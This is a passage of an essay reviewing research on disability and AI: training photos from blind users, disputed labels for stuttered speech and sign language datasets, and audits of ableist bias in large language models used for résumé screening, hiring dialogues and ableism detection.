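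For a blind user, supplying samples often means taking photographs, which many of the survey's respondents found the hardest task. Some also had other disabilities and described having to control their breathing to keep the camera still. Pictures taken at home can also show things the user never meant to share. Seehorn and colleagues point out that people have little control over which data a commercial tool keeps. Software can obscure private details before a picture leaves the phone, but a blind user can't easily check that it has.

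Whether it is fair to ask blind people for training pictures depends on what the model needs to learn. Only the owner can supply pictures of her own keys. But a particular brand of soup looks the same in every kitchen, and white canes look much alike, so a company could train its model once to recognise them for all its users. Garg and colleagues suggest a way to train a model to recognise products without asking anything of blind people at that stage. Developers would take clear pictures, blur, crop and rotate them artificially, train the model on the results, and then test it on photographs taken by blind people. Garg and colleagues did not try this themselves.

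### Could a developer break the rules?

Leaving a form field without a label breaks a web accessibility guideline, and free software can detect the mistake. *Cripping AI* sets no rules that can be checked this way. It describes its approach as "a generative framework rather than a prescriptive method", which seems to mean that it should prompt questions and ideas, and leave developers to find their own procedures.

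Tang and colleagues cite the study by Garg and colleagues as an example of bringing blind people's perspectives into the development of models. Yet a sighted team chose the question, read the photographs and scored the answers, and most of the blind participants' contribution was a survey of about ten minutes. It is unclear whether that honours cripistemologies, because the framework doesn't specify how many disabled people must take part, at which stage, or with what power to overrule others. A company could therefore run a similar survey, change nothing important and announce that it had cripped its product.

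The tenets can also conflict. Giving a blind user several descriptions to compare supports her own way of making sense of things, but it also gives her more to read. In the experiment by Chen, Iyer and Pavel, eleven of the fifteen participants preferred a compromise and ranked the summary first, ahead of the complete list.

A defender could reply that rules miss problems too. An automatic checker can confirm that an image has a description but not that the description is useful. Open questions of the kind Tang and colleagues ask might have led a developer to notice that everybody was testing on clear photographs. That is a real advantage, but once developers had noticed the problem, they could write a rule about it. They could commit to publishing a model's accuracy on blind people's own photographs, flaws included, next to its accuracy on clear ones, along with who chose the labels and how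 many attempts users needed. A company that advertised 98.5% and did not disclose 74.9% would then have broken a commitment that anyone could check.

Few of the alternatives in the table have been tested against the usual method. The experiment on variations did this for the output, with fifteen people and difficult pictures, and the touch-based tool offers some support of a different kind. Garg and colleagues measured how badly existing models handle flawed photographs but did not test whether retraining one would help. Alharbi and colleagues asked people how they contest errors but did not build a better way to do it. Xinru Tang, the first author of *Cripping AI*, also co-wrote the Garg study and *Everyday Uncertainty*, so much of the evidence for the blindness case comes from researchers connected to the framework. None of these studies compares a team that began with the three tenets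 with a competent team that tested its model on blind people's photographs and fixed what went wrong.

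## Who decides what counts as a correct answer?

Developers train an AI system to match a set of labels or reference answers, score it against them, and call them the ground truth. If the system's task is to name the contents of a tin, the labels are easy to check, because anyone can open the tin. Labels for speech and signing are harder to check. In most datasets an observer wrote them, but a person who stutters or signs may know something about what she just did that an observer can't hear or see.

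### One sentence, two transcripts

Stuttering affects more than 1% of people. A person who stutters may repeat sounds or words, stretch a syllable (a prolongation) or get stuck, sometimes in silence (a block). Speech-to-text software often transcribes this speech poorly. *Govern With, Not For* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding that the word error rate reached 50% for people with severe stutters, ten times the average for consumers.

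Word error rate is the most established measure of speech recognition. A tester lines up the system's transcript with a reference transcript and counts the words the system swapped for others (substitutions), left out (deletions) or added (insertions):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Suppose a woman says to her phone, "I I I want to to book a table". A verbatim reference transcript keeps all nine words, while a cleaned one has only the six words "I want to book a table".

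| The system writes | Error against the verbatim reference | Error against the cleaned reference |
|---|---|---|
| I want to book a table | 3 deletions / 9 words = 33% | 0% |
| I I I want to to book a table | 0% | 3 insertions / 6 words = 50% |

The recording is the same throughout, and so is the three-word difference between the transcripts. Whoever chose the reference decided which system is perfect.

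A transcript of stuttered speech can be checked against everything the speaker said, including repetitions, or against only the words they intended. Either reference can be right. A restaurant's booking service needs only the intended words, while a linguist or a speech therapist would want the repetitions. Testers often don't say which reference they used. According to *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026), most evaluations treat the two as a single ground truth and reward systems that delete disfluencies. *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (2026), a review combined with a survey, reports that many systems for stuttered speech have shifted towards transcribing the intended words without their developers saying so.

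A verbatim reference also depends on what the transcriber heard. Wepner, Eckert and colleagues (2025), in *What the Filler?*, gave the same disfluent recordings to 54 people and nine speech recognisers. Both groups struggled, more with other disfluencies than with fillers like "um".

### More than a quarter of the clips

Sep-28k is the largest public English dataset of stuttered speech, and other papers have cited it more than 170 times since 2021. It contains over 28,000 three-second clips from podcasts featuring people who stutter. Three annotators listened to each clip and marked whether it contained a block, a prolongation, a repeated sound, a repeated word or an interjection such as "um". They had learned the categories from written descriptions and audio examples. They were not clinicians, and probably none of them stuttered. Their agreement, where 1 is again perfect, was 0.62 for repeated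 words, 0.25 for blocks and 0.11 for prolongations.

In *J-j-j-just Stutter*, Sridhar and Wu (2025) used these clips to test Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and found that it did worst on repeated sounds. Both Charan Sridhar and Shaomei Wu, of *Cripping AI*, stutter and work with the nonprofit AImpower.org. Sridhar listened again to 2,621 clips, favouring those on which the original three annotators had all agreed, and he and Wu changed the labels on more than 25% of them. Most of these clips had been labelled unanimously, so agreement among the annotators was a poor guide to whether somebody who stutters would accept the label.

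The original annotators sometimes missed stuttering, but more often they marked it where Sridhar did not. When Tang, Li and Wu (2026) compared the two sets of labels in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, 939 of the 1,291 differences were events that the original annotators had marked and Sridhar had not. For prolongations it was 288 of 323. The annotators had labelled a long "ummm" of agreement, or a pause to think, as stuttering. Sridhar thought they had "followed a rigid playbook" in which every dragged sound was a prolongation and every pause a block, whereas he listened for strain in the voice. The three-second limit made things worse, because it can be hard to tell "um" from "I'm" without the rest of the sentence.

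Labels like these affect how good a model appears to be. Take one yes/no question, whether a clip contains stuttering, and suppose that people who stutter would change the answer on 25% of clips. A model matches the old labels on 90% of clips. Its agreement with the people who stutter depends on where the other 10% fall:

- If they all fall on clips where the two sets of labels agree, the model is at odds with the people who stutter on those clips as well as on the disputed 25%. It agrees with them on 65%.
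- If they all fall on disputed clips, the model sides with the people who stutter there, because a yes/no question has only one other answer. That leaves 15% in dispute, and it agrees with them on 85%.
- If the model's departures from the old labels have nothing to do with the dispute, it agrees with them on 70%.

If a developer changed the second model to match the old labels perfectly, its benchmark score would rise, but its agreement with people who stutter would fall from 85% to 75%.

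The real disagreement is smaller than in this example, because the 25% figure counts every clip on which any of the five labels changed. Individual labels differ on between 5.5% of clips (repeated words) and 12.3% (prolongations). For prolongations, a model that matched the old labels 90% of the time would match Sridhar's between 78% and 98% of the time.

The 25% also can't be read as the share of clips the original annotators got wrong, because the new set has only one label per clip, mostly from one listener, and nobody asked the people on the podcasts. When Sridhar and Wu later annotated another recording side by side, he heard a light block in the middle of a repetition and she didn't, even after they replayed it. The relabelling does show that informed listeners hear these clips quite differently from people working through a list of cues, which is reason enough to distrust small differences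 between models scored on the old labels.

### Collecting conversations and writing rules

Researchers often record stuttered speech by having somebody read a passage aloud in a laboratory. But people stutter differently depending on who is listening and why they are talking, and some are less willing to stutter openly around people who don't stutter. Li and Wu's *I Want to Publicize My Stutter* describes a dataset of 72 adult speakers recorded by StammerTalk, a volunteer community of Chinese-speaking people who stutter. The speakers had unscripted conversations about whatever mattered to them, with interviewers who were community members or allies. They also dictated voice commands, a common reason for talking to a machine. Professional annotators who don't stutter transcribed the recordings, and a StammerTalk volunteer checked their work. The community had insisted on verbatim transcripts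 so that speech recognisers would stop erasing its members' disfluencies.

AImpower.org, which worked with StammerTalk, is now building a similar English dataset. Its account of the project, *Stuttering advocates data insights*, sets a target of about 50 hours. The group had recorded 51 people by the time of the annotation study. This time it wanted people who stutter to write the labelling rules from the start, whereas in the Mandarin project they had mostly corrected labels afterwards.

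Tang, Li and Wu first interviewed Sridhar and Rong Gong, a co-founder of StammerTalk, who had both annotated stuttered speech for their work. They drafted rules and tested them in workshops, where several people annotated the same five-minute recording and argued about the differences. Two speech-language pathologists, one of whom stutters, repeated the exercise on two more recordings. Finally, four people who had contributed recordings reviewed the annotations of their own speech.

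One argument was about a man who said "how", stalled, and then seemed to stretch the "h" of a second "how". Sridhar called this a block, though by sound alone it is a repeated word followed by a prolongation. He compared a prolongation to pushing a heavy door slowly open, and a block to bumping into a jammed door again and again. On his account, the man had gone back to "how" on purpose to try it again, and the stretched "h" was the sound of him trying to get past the block.

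The finished rules contain much of this sort of knowledge. Annotators should listen for breathing before and after a sentence, and should check the sound wave as well as the segments that the software marks as speech, because the software tends to skip silent blocks. Developers also often trim silence from the recordings they use to train a recogniser, and a voice assistant built that way is liable to interrupt somebody during a block. Word error rate may not reveal the fault if the testers trimmed silence from their recordings too.

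The rules also warn annotators not to apply these hints mechanically. Jia Bin, the pathologist who stutters, would have paid less attention to breathing, since some people use their breathing to avoid a stutter. Wu replied that someone who is avoiding a stutter is surely stuttering. Jia called this the "one-million-dollar question", and they did not resolve it.

One of the project's two practical tools is a notation that records both transcripts at once. An annotator writes "[pr-pr-pr-]/sprepare" when someone repeats the first sound of "prepare" three times. A developer can then delete the label and the bracketed text to get "prepare", or delete only the symbols to get "pr-pr-pr-prepare". Annotators therefore don't have to decide which transcript later users will want.

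The other replaces majority voting with successive reviews. One person annotates a recording, a second reviews the annotation, and a third reviews it again, with more experienced people added if needed. This gives knowledge more weight than the number of annotators who agree, which is sensible when two out of three may share a misconception. But it also gives the last reviewer a lot of power, and unless the project keeps the earlier versions, a minority view disappears as it would in a vote. One speaker, Adedotun, suggested a mixed label for uncertain cases, meaning "block or prolongation".

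In the sessions, the speakers noticed things the annotators had missed. Tatianna agreed that a passage one annotator had marked as repetitions sounded like repetitions, but she knows that her blocks come out that way. Adedotun and Amina found small interjections that both annotators had missed. For a smart speaker or a text message, the four speakers mostly wanted the cleaned transcript, but they saw more use for the verbatim one with strangers. Tatianna remembered a job interview in which her stutter was taken for incompetence, and wished she had an accurate record of it.

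Eight participants can't represent everyone who stutters, and Tang, Li and Wu say theirs were probably better off and more comfortable with technology than most. The rules also keep the five categories from Sep-28k, which came from outside the community. The researchers didn't train a recogniser on the labels to test whether it served people who stutter any better, which is the evidence that would persuade a speech engineer.

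### Who may use the recordings, and for what

Labels may need to change after a dataset comes out, so someone needs the authority to revise them. AImpower.org has given this job to what it calls data stewards. The first two are Kerrigan, the pathologist who doesn't stutter, and Benji, one of the four speakers, who works in AI. They review the annotations for every speaker and can revise them as the community's understanding changes.

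Who gets to use the recordings is a harder question. A recording identifies the speaker by her voice, and may reveal a stutter she hasn't told her employer about. Li and colleagues interviewed eight organisers and researchers close to the stuttering community, six of whom stutter, and then surveyed 149 people who stutter, 83 in China and 66 in the United States. Respondents in both countries were most willing to share recordings with universities and stuttering nonprofits, and least willing to share them with companies and the media. On average, they rated safeguards such as vetting users, regular reports on use and an easy way to delete their data at roughly 4 out of 5. Payment was their least important reason for taking part. The clearest difference between the countries was over using recordings for commercial products, which Chinese respondents accepted far more readily (4.3 out of 5)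 than Americans (3.2).

The interviewees wanted consent in tiers, so that somebody could agree to audio but refuse video, or allow research but refuse publication. They also wanted a person to approve each request for access. Natalie, a professor who co-founded a database of disfluent speech, already works this way. She turned down somebody who wanted the recordings for an art installation, because the speakers hadn't given them for that, and she removed one speaker's data when the request came years later. (Taking a recording out of a database doesn't take it out of a model that has already learned from it, which is an argument for vetting users early.)

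Small groups find this expensive. The organiser of the Library of Disfluent Voices, an open collection, was running out of time, so he took most of the release form's wording from ChatGPT. He realised only later that a technology company might want the recordings. Two of the people behind the Mandarin dataset spent nearly a year on the legal work needed to share it with researchers outside China. Communities can hardly govern their own data if only universities and companies can afford lawyers. Li and colleagues call for consent templates and legal help that small groups could use.

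### Gloves that spell

Sign language technology has the same problem with its answer keys, and it is worse in one respect because many of the people who write them don't know the language. The best-known example is the translation glove, which engineers have repeatedly reinvented. Sensors record the shape of the wearer's hand, and software turns that shape into a letter of the English alphabet.

A glove can score 100% if the answer key consists only of the 26 letters of the alphabet. Signers do spell out some words letter by letter, and the handshape carries much of the information when they do. But American Sign Language (ASL) is a full language with its own grammar, as the linguist William Stokoe demonstrated in the 1960s, and much of that grammar lies outside the handshape. A perfect score on the alphabet is therefore little evidence that a glove can translate ASL.

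The glove also puts the work on the deaf person, who wears equipment that gets in the way of her signing while the hearing person reads the result. In *Cripping AI*, Tang and colleagues cite an essay by Alex Lu, a deaf machine-learning researcher, titled "Deaf People Don't Need New Communication Tools — Everyone Else Does". A device that recognises letters has modest uses, such as tutoring hearing people who are learning to fingerspell, but deaf critics object to calling it a translator.

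### When interpreters set the standard

Most current research uses video, which can at least capture the face. In *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research*, Desai, De Meulder and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers from January 2021 to November 2023 on systems that take signing as input. All five reviewers are deaf or hard of hearing. They chose this deliberately so they could discuss bias without having to manage hearing colleagues' feelings.

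One review found 43 public sign language datasets. Sixteen contain only deaf or hard of hearing signers, twelve don't say who the signers are, and three contain only interpreters. Those three appear in 41 of the 60 papers on continuous signing, meaning whole sentences rather than single signs. They are popular because they come from television broadcasts, which provide a lot of signing with ready-made text. But most interpreters are hearing, and they sign under pressure while somebody else is talking. Scoring systems on this signing favours those that understand interpreters, so deaf people may have to sign more like interpreters to use them. One of the three datasets is taken from BBC programmes, and its makers discuss this problem at length, but most researchers who use it don't.

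Xiao and Feiyan (2013), in *Sign language interpreting on Chinese TV*, counted more than 170 channels with interpreted programmes, but the interpreters can be hard for deaf people to follow. Tang and colleagues cite a Chinese survey, published in 2013, of more than 10,000 deaf signers, in which fewer than 10% could fully understand televised interpreting. Tang, Chang and colleagues (2023) put the share who can effectively understand it in official TV news at about 8%. One reason is that hearing interpreters tend to keep to Chinese grammar while they sign. *Cripping AI* compares this to translating *quatre-vingts*, the French for eighty, as "four-twenties".

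The survey is old, relied on viewers' own judgement, and concerned Chinese television, whereas the benchmarks include British and German broadcasts. The interpreter is also not always to blame. China Daily pointed out in 2021 that state news is full of abstract political terms and leaves interpreters no time to explain them, so they condense or skip, and even a brilliant interpreter would lose some viewers. Still, the finding undermines the assumption that broadcast interpreting is a safe model of how deaf people sign. Desai and colleagues cite research in which deaf viewers had trouble with the kind of broadcasts that supply the AI datasets, but they don't provide a direct measurement. Someone could get one by testing a model trained on interpreters on deaf people's conversations and reporting how far the score drops.

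Signing avatars, animated figures that sign on screen, show why it matters who judges a system. In 2020, China's broadcasting regulator proposed developing them, partly because interpreters are scarce. According to Sixth Tone, they have been most popular with viewers outside the Deaf community. Asking deaf viewers for their opinion is better, but their answers can also mislead. The deaf scholar Maartje De Meulder has observed that people who have put up with poor interpreting all their lives may treat an avatar as "another signing style they'll have to put up with". Tang and colleagues therefore want evaluation teams that include linguists and translators as well as deaf users. It would also help to test viewers on what the avatar signed instead of asking whether they liked it.

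### One English word per sign

About half of the papers in the review (51) use glosses, which are written words that stand for signs. Linguists use glosses too, but they usually design them for a particular project and show them alongside the signing. AI researchers often reuse existing glosses and treat them as the meaning of the signing.

Desai and colleagues give some examples from WLASL, a dataset assembled from online sources, of labels that follow English rather than ASL. ASL has different signs for "present" meaning a gift and "present" meaning now, but the dataset labels both PRESENT, so a model isn't penalised for confusing them. The dataset also has separate labels, DORM and DORMITORY, for the same sign, so a model that recognises the sign perfectly can still be marked wrong.

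Better datasets have subtler problems. The deaf and hard of hearing signers recorded for ASL Citizen each had to copy another signer's version of a sign. Contributors to Sem-Lex, a similar dataset, could give their own sign, but the project discarded it if it wasn't already on its list. Both methods produce a clean answer key, but dictionaries of ASL have historically favoured white signers, so a project can recruit Black signers and then discard the signs they use among themselves. Two of the five reviewers had worked on ASL Citizen, and they include it in their criticism.

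### What deaf researchers would work on

In 64 of the 101 papers, the main motive was to remove communication barriers between deaf people and hearing society. Desai and colleagues don't deny that these barriers exist, but they object that this aim has crowded out others, and that researchers who start from it nearly always end up building a translator into a spoken language. They want more work on sign languages for their own sake, such as software that helps linguists annotate the components of signs or predicts how closely a sign resembles its meaning. *Cripping AI* adds online sign dictionaries and wikis that signers build together.

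Developers would approach sign language translation differently if they began with what deaf people do. Tang and colleagues describe deaf people who make online videos and mix several varieties of signing with captions, mouthed words and pictures so that viewers with different backgrounds can follow. They may invent a sign for a concept that has no settled one, such as a brand name. A test that accepts only one English sentence per clip can't give credit for any of this.

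The reviewers want deaf researchers to lead the field, beyond the usual advice to include a deaf collaborator. In their experience, deaf researchers are often invited after the idea, the team and sometimes the results are settled. There are also far too few deaf researchers to join every project, and those who decline may feel they have let their community down. The reviewers therefore ask hearing colleagues to give deaf researchers some control over the research agenda and to take on supporting work, such as arranging access and training deaf students.

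The five reviewers acknowledge weaknesses in this proposal. Some projects already advertise deaf leadership that amounts to very little. Putting deaf people in charge may also favour those who already have the most influence, and the reviewers count their own education among their privileges. Selecting for fluency could also exclude people. About 95% of deaf children have hearing parents, and many learn to sign late or not at all, so a deaf-led project that recorded only people who had signed since infancy would still leave out most deaf people.

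### The cost of several right answers

If developers accept more than one answer key, they lose a useful way to compare systems. Two laboratories that use the same key can find out whose system is better, but with several keys, each could publish only its best score. Speech engineers reasonably fear that "it depends on the speaker" will become an excuse for never counting any output as wrong.

For transcripts, a fairly simple remedy is to score each system against both a verbatim and an intended reference, as Toyin and colleagues did with 11 speech recognisers. The systems can still be compared, and the two scores show what each is good at. Real mistakes still count, because a system that outputs "cook a table" is wrong on either reference.

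Averaging the two scores would be a mistake, though. Suppose a third system transcribes the woman with the phone as "I I want to book a table". This drops two words from the verbatim version (a 22% error rate) and adds one to the cleaned version (17%), for an average of 19%. The exact verbatim transcript averages 25%, so it would rank below the half-cleaned one, even though nobody asked for a half-cleaned transcript. Testers should tell the system which transcript the user wants and score it against that one.

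Somebody still has to choose the default, and the speaker isn't the only person it affects. A man who stutters may want his captions verbatim, while a deaf colleague reading them in a fast meeting may prefer fewer words. Captioning software could let each of them choose what appears on their own screen, but the company's saved transcript can't suit both.

Labels for stuttering events such as blocks are harder, because there is no short list of acceptable answers. Developers can keep every annotator's label, not just the one chosen as correct, and report a model's agreement with several groups of listeners. Since stewards may revise the labels, developers should state which version they used with every published score. Rong Gong found that people he trained to annotate stuttering could agree on roughly 80% of cases, and he thought complete agreement was impossible. If he is right, a model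 that matches one annotator 95% of the time has probably learned that annotator's habits.

Scale is the most serious objection. Companies train speech recognisers on thousands of hours of mostly fluent speech, while AImpower.org is aiming for 50 hours in English. Three rounds of review by people who know stuttering well will always be slower than paying crowdworkers. Some researchers get around the shortage with synthetic data. For LibriStutter, they inserted artificial stutters into audiobook recordings by 50 fluent speakers. This produces many examples with certain labels, but the examples only show what someone who doesn't stutter imagines stuttering to be, and they lack the breathing and strain that Sridhar listens for. The review in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* found heavy use of synthetic speech, even though people who stutter are willing to donate recordings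 of their own.

Developers could train on large, cheap datasets and test on small, carefully made ones, much as Garg and colleagues suggested for product photographs. A test set takes far fewer hours to make than a training set, and its mistakes do more damage because they mislead everyone who relies on the score. Developers of sign language models could likewise keep training on broadcasts, as long as they reported results on deaf signers.

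Carefully collected datasets may also grow. The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) at the University of Illinois is recruiting American adults who stutter, and each volunteer meets a mentor from AImpower.org, which connects the community with developers of speech AI. The project could record far more voices than a small nonprofit can by itself. It will also test the preferences that people who stutter expressed in the survey, where they were wary of companies and wanted to hear what became of their recordings.

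## Do general-purpose AI models reproduce ableism, and does disability expertise reduce it?

Ableism in a chatbot's answers is harder to identify than an error in speech software, which a speaker can check by comparing the transcript with what she said. If a chatbot calls a disabled woman inspiring for holding a job, or ranks another applicant above her, either answer might look reasonable by itself. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many answers, mostly from large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

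The early evidence came from disabled people's reactions to the models' output. In 2023 Vinitha Gadiraju and colleagues ran focus groups, and according to *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, the participants found the output subtly offensive and reductive. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) reused a prompt from that study, which asks for a short story about a disabled person doing a job or a task. In one story, a blind character called Emily makes coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment". A third of the disabled readers called that sentence ableist because it praises her for something ordinary.

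### The résumé experiment

In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for disability bias in ranking CVs. They used the real CV of a team member, a disabled graduate student in computer science, and a real advertisement for a student researcher at a large software company. The student had already passed a recruiter's first screening for that job. The team made versions of the CV with four added items: a leadership award, a $2,000 scholarship, a place on a panel and membership of a student organisation. In each version, the items mentioned either disability in general or one of five conditions. GPT-4 ranked each version against the original CV ten times.

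The longer CV had everything in the plain one plus four achievements, so it should have won every time, but it won only 15 of 60 comparisons. The version that mentioned autism never won, and the one that mentioned deafness won once. Extra awards unrelated to disability did not hurt a CV in the same way. However, GPT-4 was inconsistent, declaring a tie only seven times in ten when the team gave it two identical CVs.

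In its explanations of the rankings, GPT-4 described the candidate with the autism items as weaker on leadership, although that CV had the additional leadership award. It described the candidate with the depression items as focused on "personal challenges", which the CV never mentioned. It used the word "commendable" 30 times about the longer CVs and never about the plain one. A language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so these remarks are better evidence of what recruiters would read than of what caused the rankings.

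### Adding disability justice

Glazko and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can tailor by describing what it should do. They told it to avoid ableism, incorporate the principles of disability justice and show a commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion. Over several rounds of conversation, the tool turned this into a paragraph of standing instructions. These gave the GPT a "special emphasis on disability justice", described it as aware that disabled people are underrepresented at work, and directed it to advocate for equitable hiring. The team calls this training, but they changed only the instructions and left the underlying model unchanged.

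| Condition named in the CV | Wins out of 10, ordinary GPT-4 | Wins out of 10, custom GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Disability (general) | 5 | 10 |
| Deaf | 1 | 9 |
| Blind | 5 | 8 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

The instructions clearly helped overall, but the longer CV still lost 23 times. Results for depression did not improve at all, which Glazko and colleagues suspect reflects the heavier stigma attached to mental illness. Among individual conditions, only the gains for deafness and for general disability were statistically significant, partly because each condition had only ten trials. The researchers, who are disabled academics, ask readers not to report the success without the failures.

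The experiment is also limited because the CV that mentioned disability was the better one in every pair. A model that had learned to read CVs fairly would score well, but so would one that had learned to favour any mention of disability. Pairs in which the disabled candidate was slightly weaker would have distinguished the two models.

It is also debatable how much of the team's considerable disability expertise reached the model, because the instructions name disability justice without explaining any of its principles. One of those principles, that people have worth whether or not they are productive, would be awkward to apply in a program that ranks people by their usefulness to an employer.

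Other attempts to reduce bias in models through instructions have had mixed results. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), a study of race and gender cues in résumés, reviews several. In one, fairness instructions hid the bias at a surface level. In another, simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the employer and the job, and the models then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. Nobody seems to have tested the disability justice instructions in a similar way.

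### Later hiring audits

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested how answers to the disability question on many American job applications affect which candidates AI models choose. They gave five models three candidates with the same name, gender, race and qualifications. One had declared a disability, one had declared none and one had preferred not to answer. Over about 102,000 trials and 16 occupations, all five models most often chose the candidate who had declared no disability. Mistral-7B's explanation was that this candidate had presumably "built a career without needing accommodations".

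The models had to pick one of the three candidates, so an unbiased model would have picked each about a third of the time. Employers have an easy remedy, because they usually collect these answers separately from the CV and don't need to show them to the model. That wouldn't help the student with the four awards, whose disability is part of her record.

Another audit, *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025), asked six mostly newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write a conversation between two hiring managers about an applicant for a job as a teacher or a software developer. The researchers varied the applicant's disability, gender, nationality and caste, and collected 2,820 conversations. They looked for eight kinds of harm, such as doubting a person's competence because of a disability, treating technology as what "fixes" them, or valuing them as a diversity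 statistic. Four experts with lived experience of disability checked the definitions of these harms. Three of the researchers practised labelling on 60 conversations, raising their agreement from 0.37 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a newer model, GPT-5, labelled most of the rest.

At least one of the harms appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled applicants. Every such conversation generated by the small model Llama 3.1 cast doubt on the applicant's competence. Gemini's output included a fictional autistic developer who "writes bug-free code", which sounds flattering but sets an unrealistic standard. The three harms that can affect any marginalised group rose by a further 10 to 51% when the disabled applicant was also a woman, transgender or Dalit (from the castes that Indian society has treated as lowest), compared with 6% for men and members of the dominant Brahmin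 caste.

These figures may partly reflect the prompt, which listed the applicant's disability beside a few facts such as age and experience, so the imaginary managers had little else to discuss. The definition of technoableism covers the remark that people with the right tools "can be just as productive as anyone else", which some blind programmers would be glad to hear from a manager. 43.3% of the conversations about an applicant with no stated identity also contained a "harm", which suggests that the labels pick up some ordinary hiring talk. Several of the measures were at or near 100% for every model, so they can't show which model is better or whether a new version has improved. The measures also count what the managers say, not whether the applicant gets the job.

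Phutane and colleagues ran the conversations through four tools that companies use to screen text for abuse, including OpenAI's moderation system and Microsoft's, and none gave a score high enough to flag anything. The tools screen for hatred and insults, and polite condescension contains neither, so a company that reviewed its model with these tools alone would miss it.

The models in all the disability audits date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced most of them. Bias can also reverse between model generations, as *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found when it audited 14 models for racial bias. The 2024 résumé result is therefore a poor guide to what a recruiter's software does today, and researchers would need to repeat the test to find out.

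### Who gets left out of the advice

People also ask chatbots how to make places accessible. Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Left Behind?*, put 35 general questions to 17 models, such as how workplaces could become more welcoming to disabled people. They sorted disabilities into nine categories and scored each answer by the share it mentioned:

coverage = categories mentioned / 9

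The score is the share of nine disability categories that an answer mentions, so one that mentions mobility, hearing and mental health scores 3/9, or 0.33. Average scores ranged from 0.435 for a small Qwen model to 0.638 for GPT-4.1, or about four to six categories per answer. The answers often mentioned vision, hearing and mobility but rarely speech, so a manager who followed the advice would probably install a ramp but overlook an employee who stutters in meetings.

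GPT-4.1's first place deserves little weight because GPT-4.1 also drafted the questions and graded the answers, although people checked the questions and a second model also graded. The score also rewards answers that list categories. "Ask each employee what she needs, and pay for it" is excellent advice but would score zero because it names no category. The uneven coverage is harder to dismiss, since the same rule applied to all nine.

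Some assumptions appear only when a model describes people interacting. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) reports 120 simulations in which GPT-4o-mini played four characters, one of them autistic, working together on a group task. The researchers interviewed each character afterwards. The model's answers mostly made the non-autistic characters responsible for accommodating the autistic one, and described the autistic character as struggling and outside the norm.

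Park and colleagues studied how the model represents autism, which matters because autistic people and their colleagues already ask chatbots to interpret each other. No autistic person took part in these conversations, so they aren't evidence of how autistic people behave, and the researchers don't claim they are. Park and colleagues recommend building the double empathy problem, the theory behind *NeuroBridge*, into models so that they treat a misunderstanding as something both sides have to resolve.

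### Judging whether a remark is ableist

Companies could use AI to detect ableist language, including in their own models' output, but someone first has to decide what counts as ableist. Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, asked 175 disabled people, 130 in the United States and 45 in India, to rate how ableist social media comments were on a scale from 0 to 10. They gave the same task to four American models and four Indian ones.

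| Comment | Average ableism rating, India | Average ableism rating, US |
|---|---|---|
| "All people with disabilities are defective" | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| "Are you sure your partner loves you?" | 8.1 | 0.7 |
| "But you're so young to be on all this medication!" | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| "It's amazing how positive you are!" | 1.6 | 5.3 |

American participants thought the remark about the partner was rude to anybody, disabled or not, while Indian participants thought it implied that the partner stays out of pity. The pattern reversed for praise, which many Indian participants took as kindly meant. One said they sometimes did want credit for staying positive in a world that wasn't built for them.

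The American models rated the ableist comments higher than the Indian or American participants did. Gemini averaged 9.3, against 7.0 for the Indian participants and 6.5 for the Americans. Most of the Indian models rated the comments too low, and Airavata averaged only 4.0. The American models scored "What is wrong with you?" at 8.3 for toxicity in English but 3.2 in Hindi, while Indian participants' ratings hardly changed between the two languages overall. Mentioning India in the prompt made little difference to most models.

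Three to five people rated each comment, so the average for any one comment is unreliable. The larger difficulty is deciding what a model should aim for when disabled people disagree. Phutane and Vashistha treat the Indian participants' ratings as the ground truth for India, yet they also write that these participants were "overlooking the infantilizing or dismissive tone" of some comments. Both positions are understandable, but a developer can't train a model towards both. A moderation tool could at least avoid deleting a comment that its recipient found encouraging.

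Smith and colleagues found disagreement within a single country's disability community too. They asked 110 disabled people, all with some training in diversity or disability, to mark and correct ableist phrases in the stories from GPT-4o. Agreement was only 0.18 for the story about a character with reduced mobility, and the highest agreement, for intellectual and learning disabilities, was 0.40.

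The researchers merged these notes into one "human" annotation per story and compared it with GPT-4o's annotations. They first gave GPT-4o curated anti-ableism material to learn from, but its annotations became inconsistent and overly critical. Two plain prompts, one about each sentence and one about the whole story, worked better. Giving a model expert guidance therefore does not automatically improve its output.

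Another 106 disabled people then rated both sets without knowing that one came from people. They agreed with each about 72% of the time. Overall, 44% preferred the AI's, 23% the human one and 33% neither. They liked the AI's clear and consistent layout, while many found the human notes closer to lived experience. GPT-4o had drafted the summaries in the "human" version, which the researchers then edited by hand, so the comparison was not strictly between AI and human writing. Some readers also thought the corrections went too far. A deaf participant objected that removing the mention of deafness had made the character's story poorer.

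Expertise helped more in the work on hiring conversations. Phutane and colleagues gave GPT-5 the definitions that the disabled experts had checked, and its labels matched the researchers' own with F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.97. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. They then used GPT-5's labels to retrain Llama 3.1, which had written conversations questioning every disabled applicant's competence. The retrained model detected ableism about as well as GPT-5, so a model can learn to recognise ableism that it readily produces. Phutane and colleagues did not test whether the retrained Llama would also write fairer conversations.

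### What an assistant does with a disclosed disability

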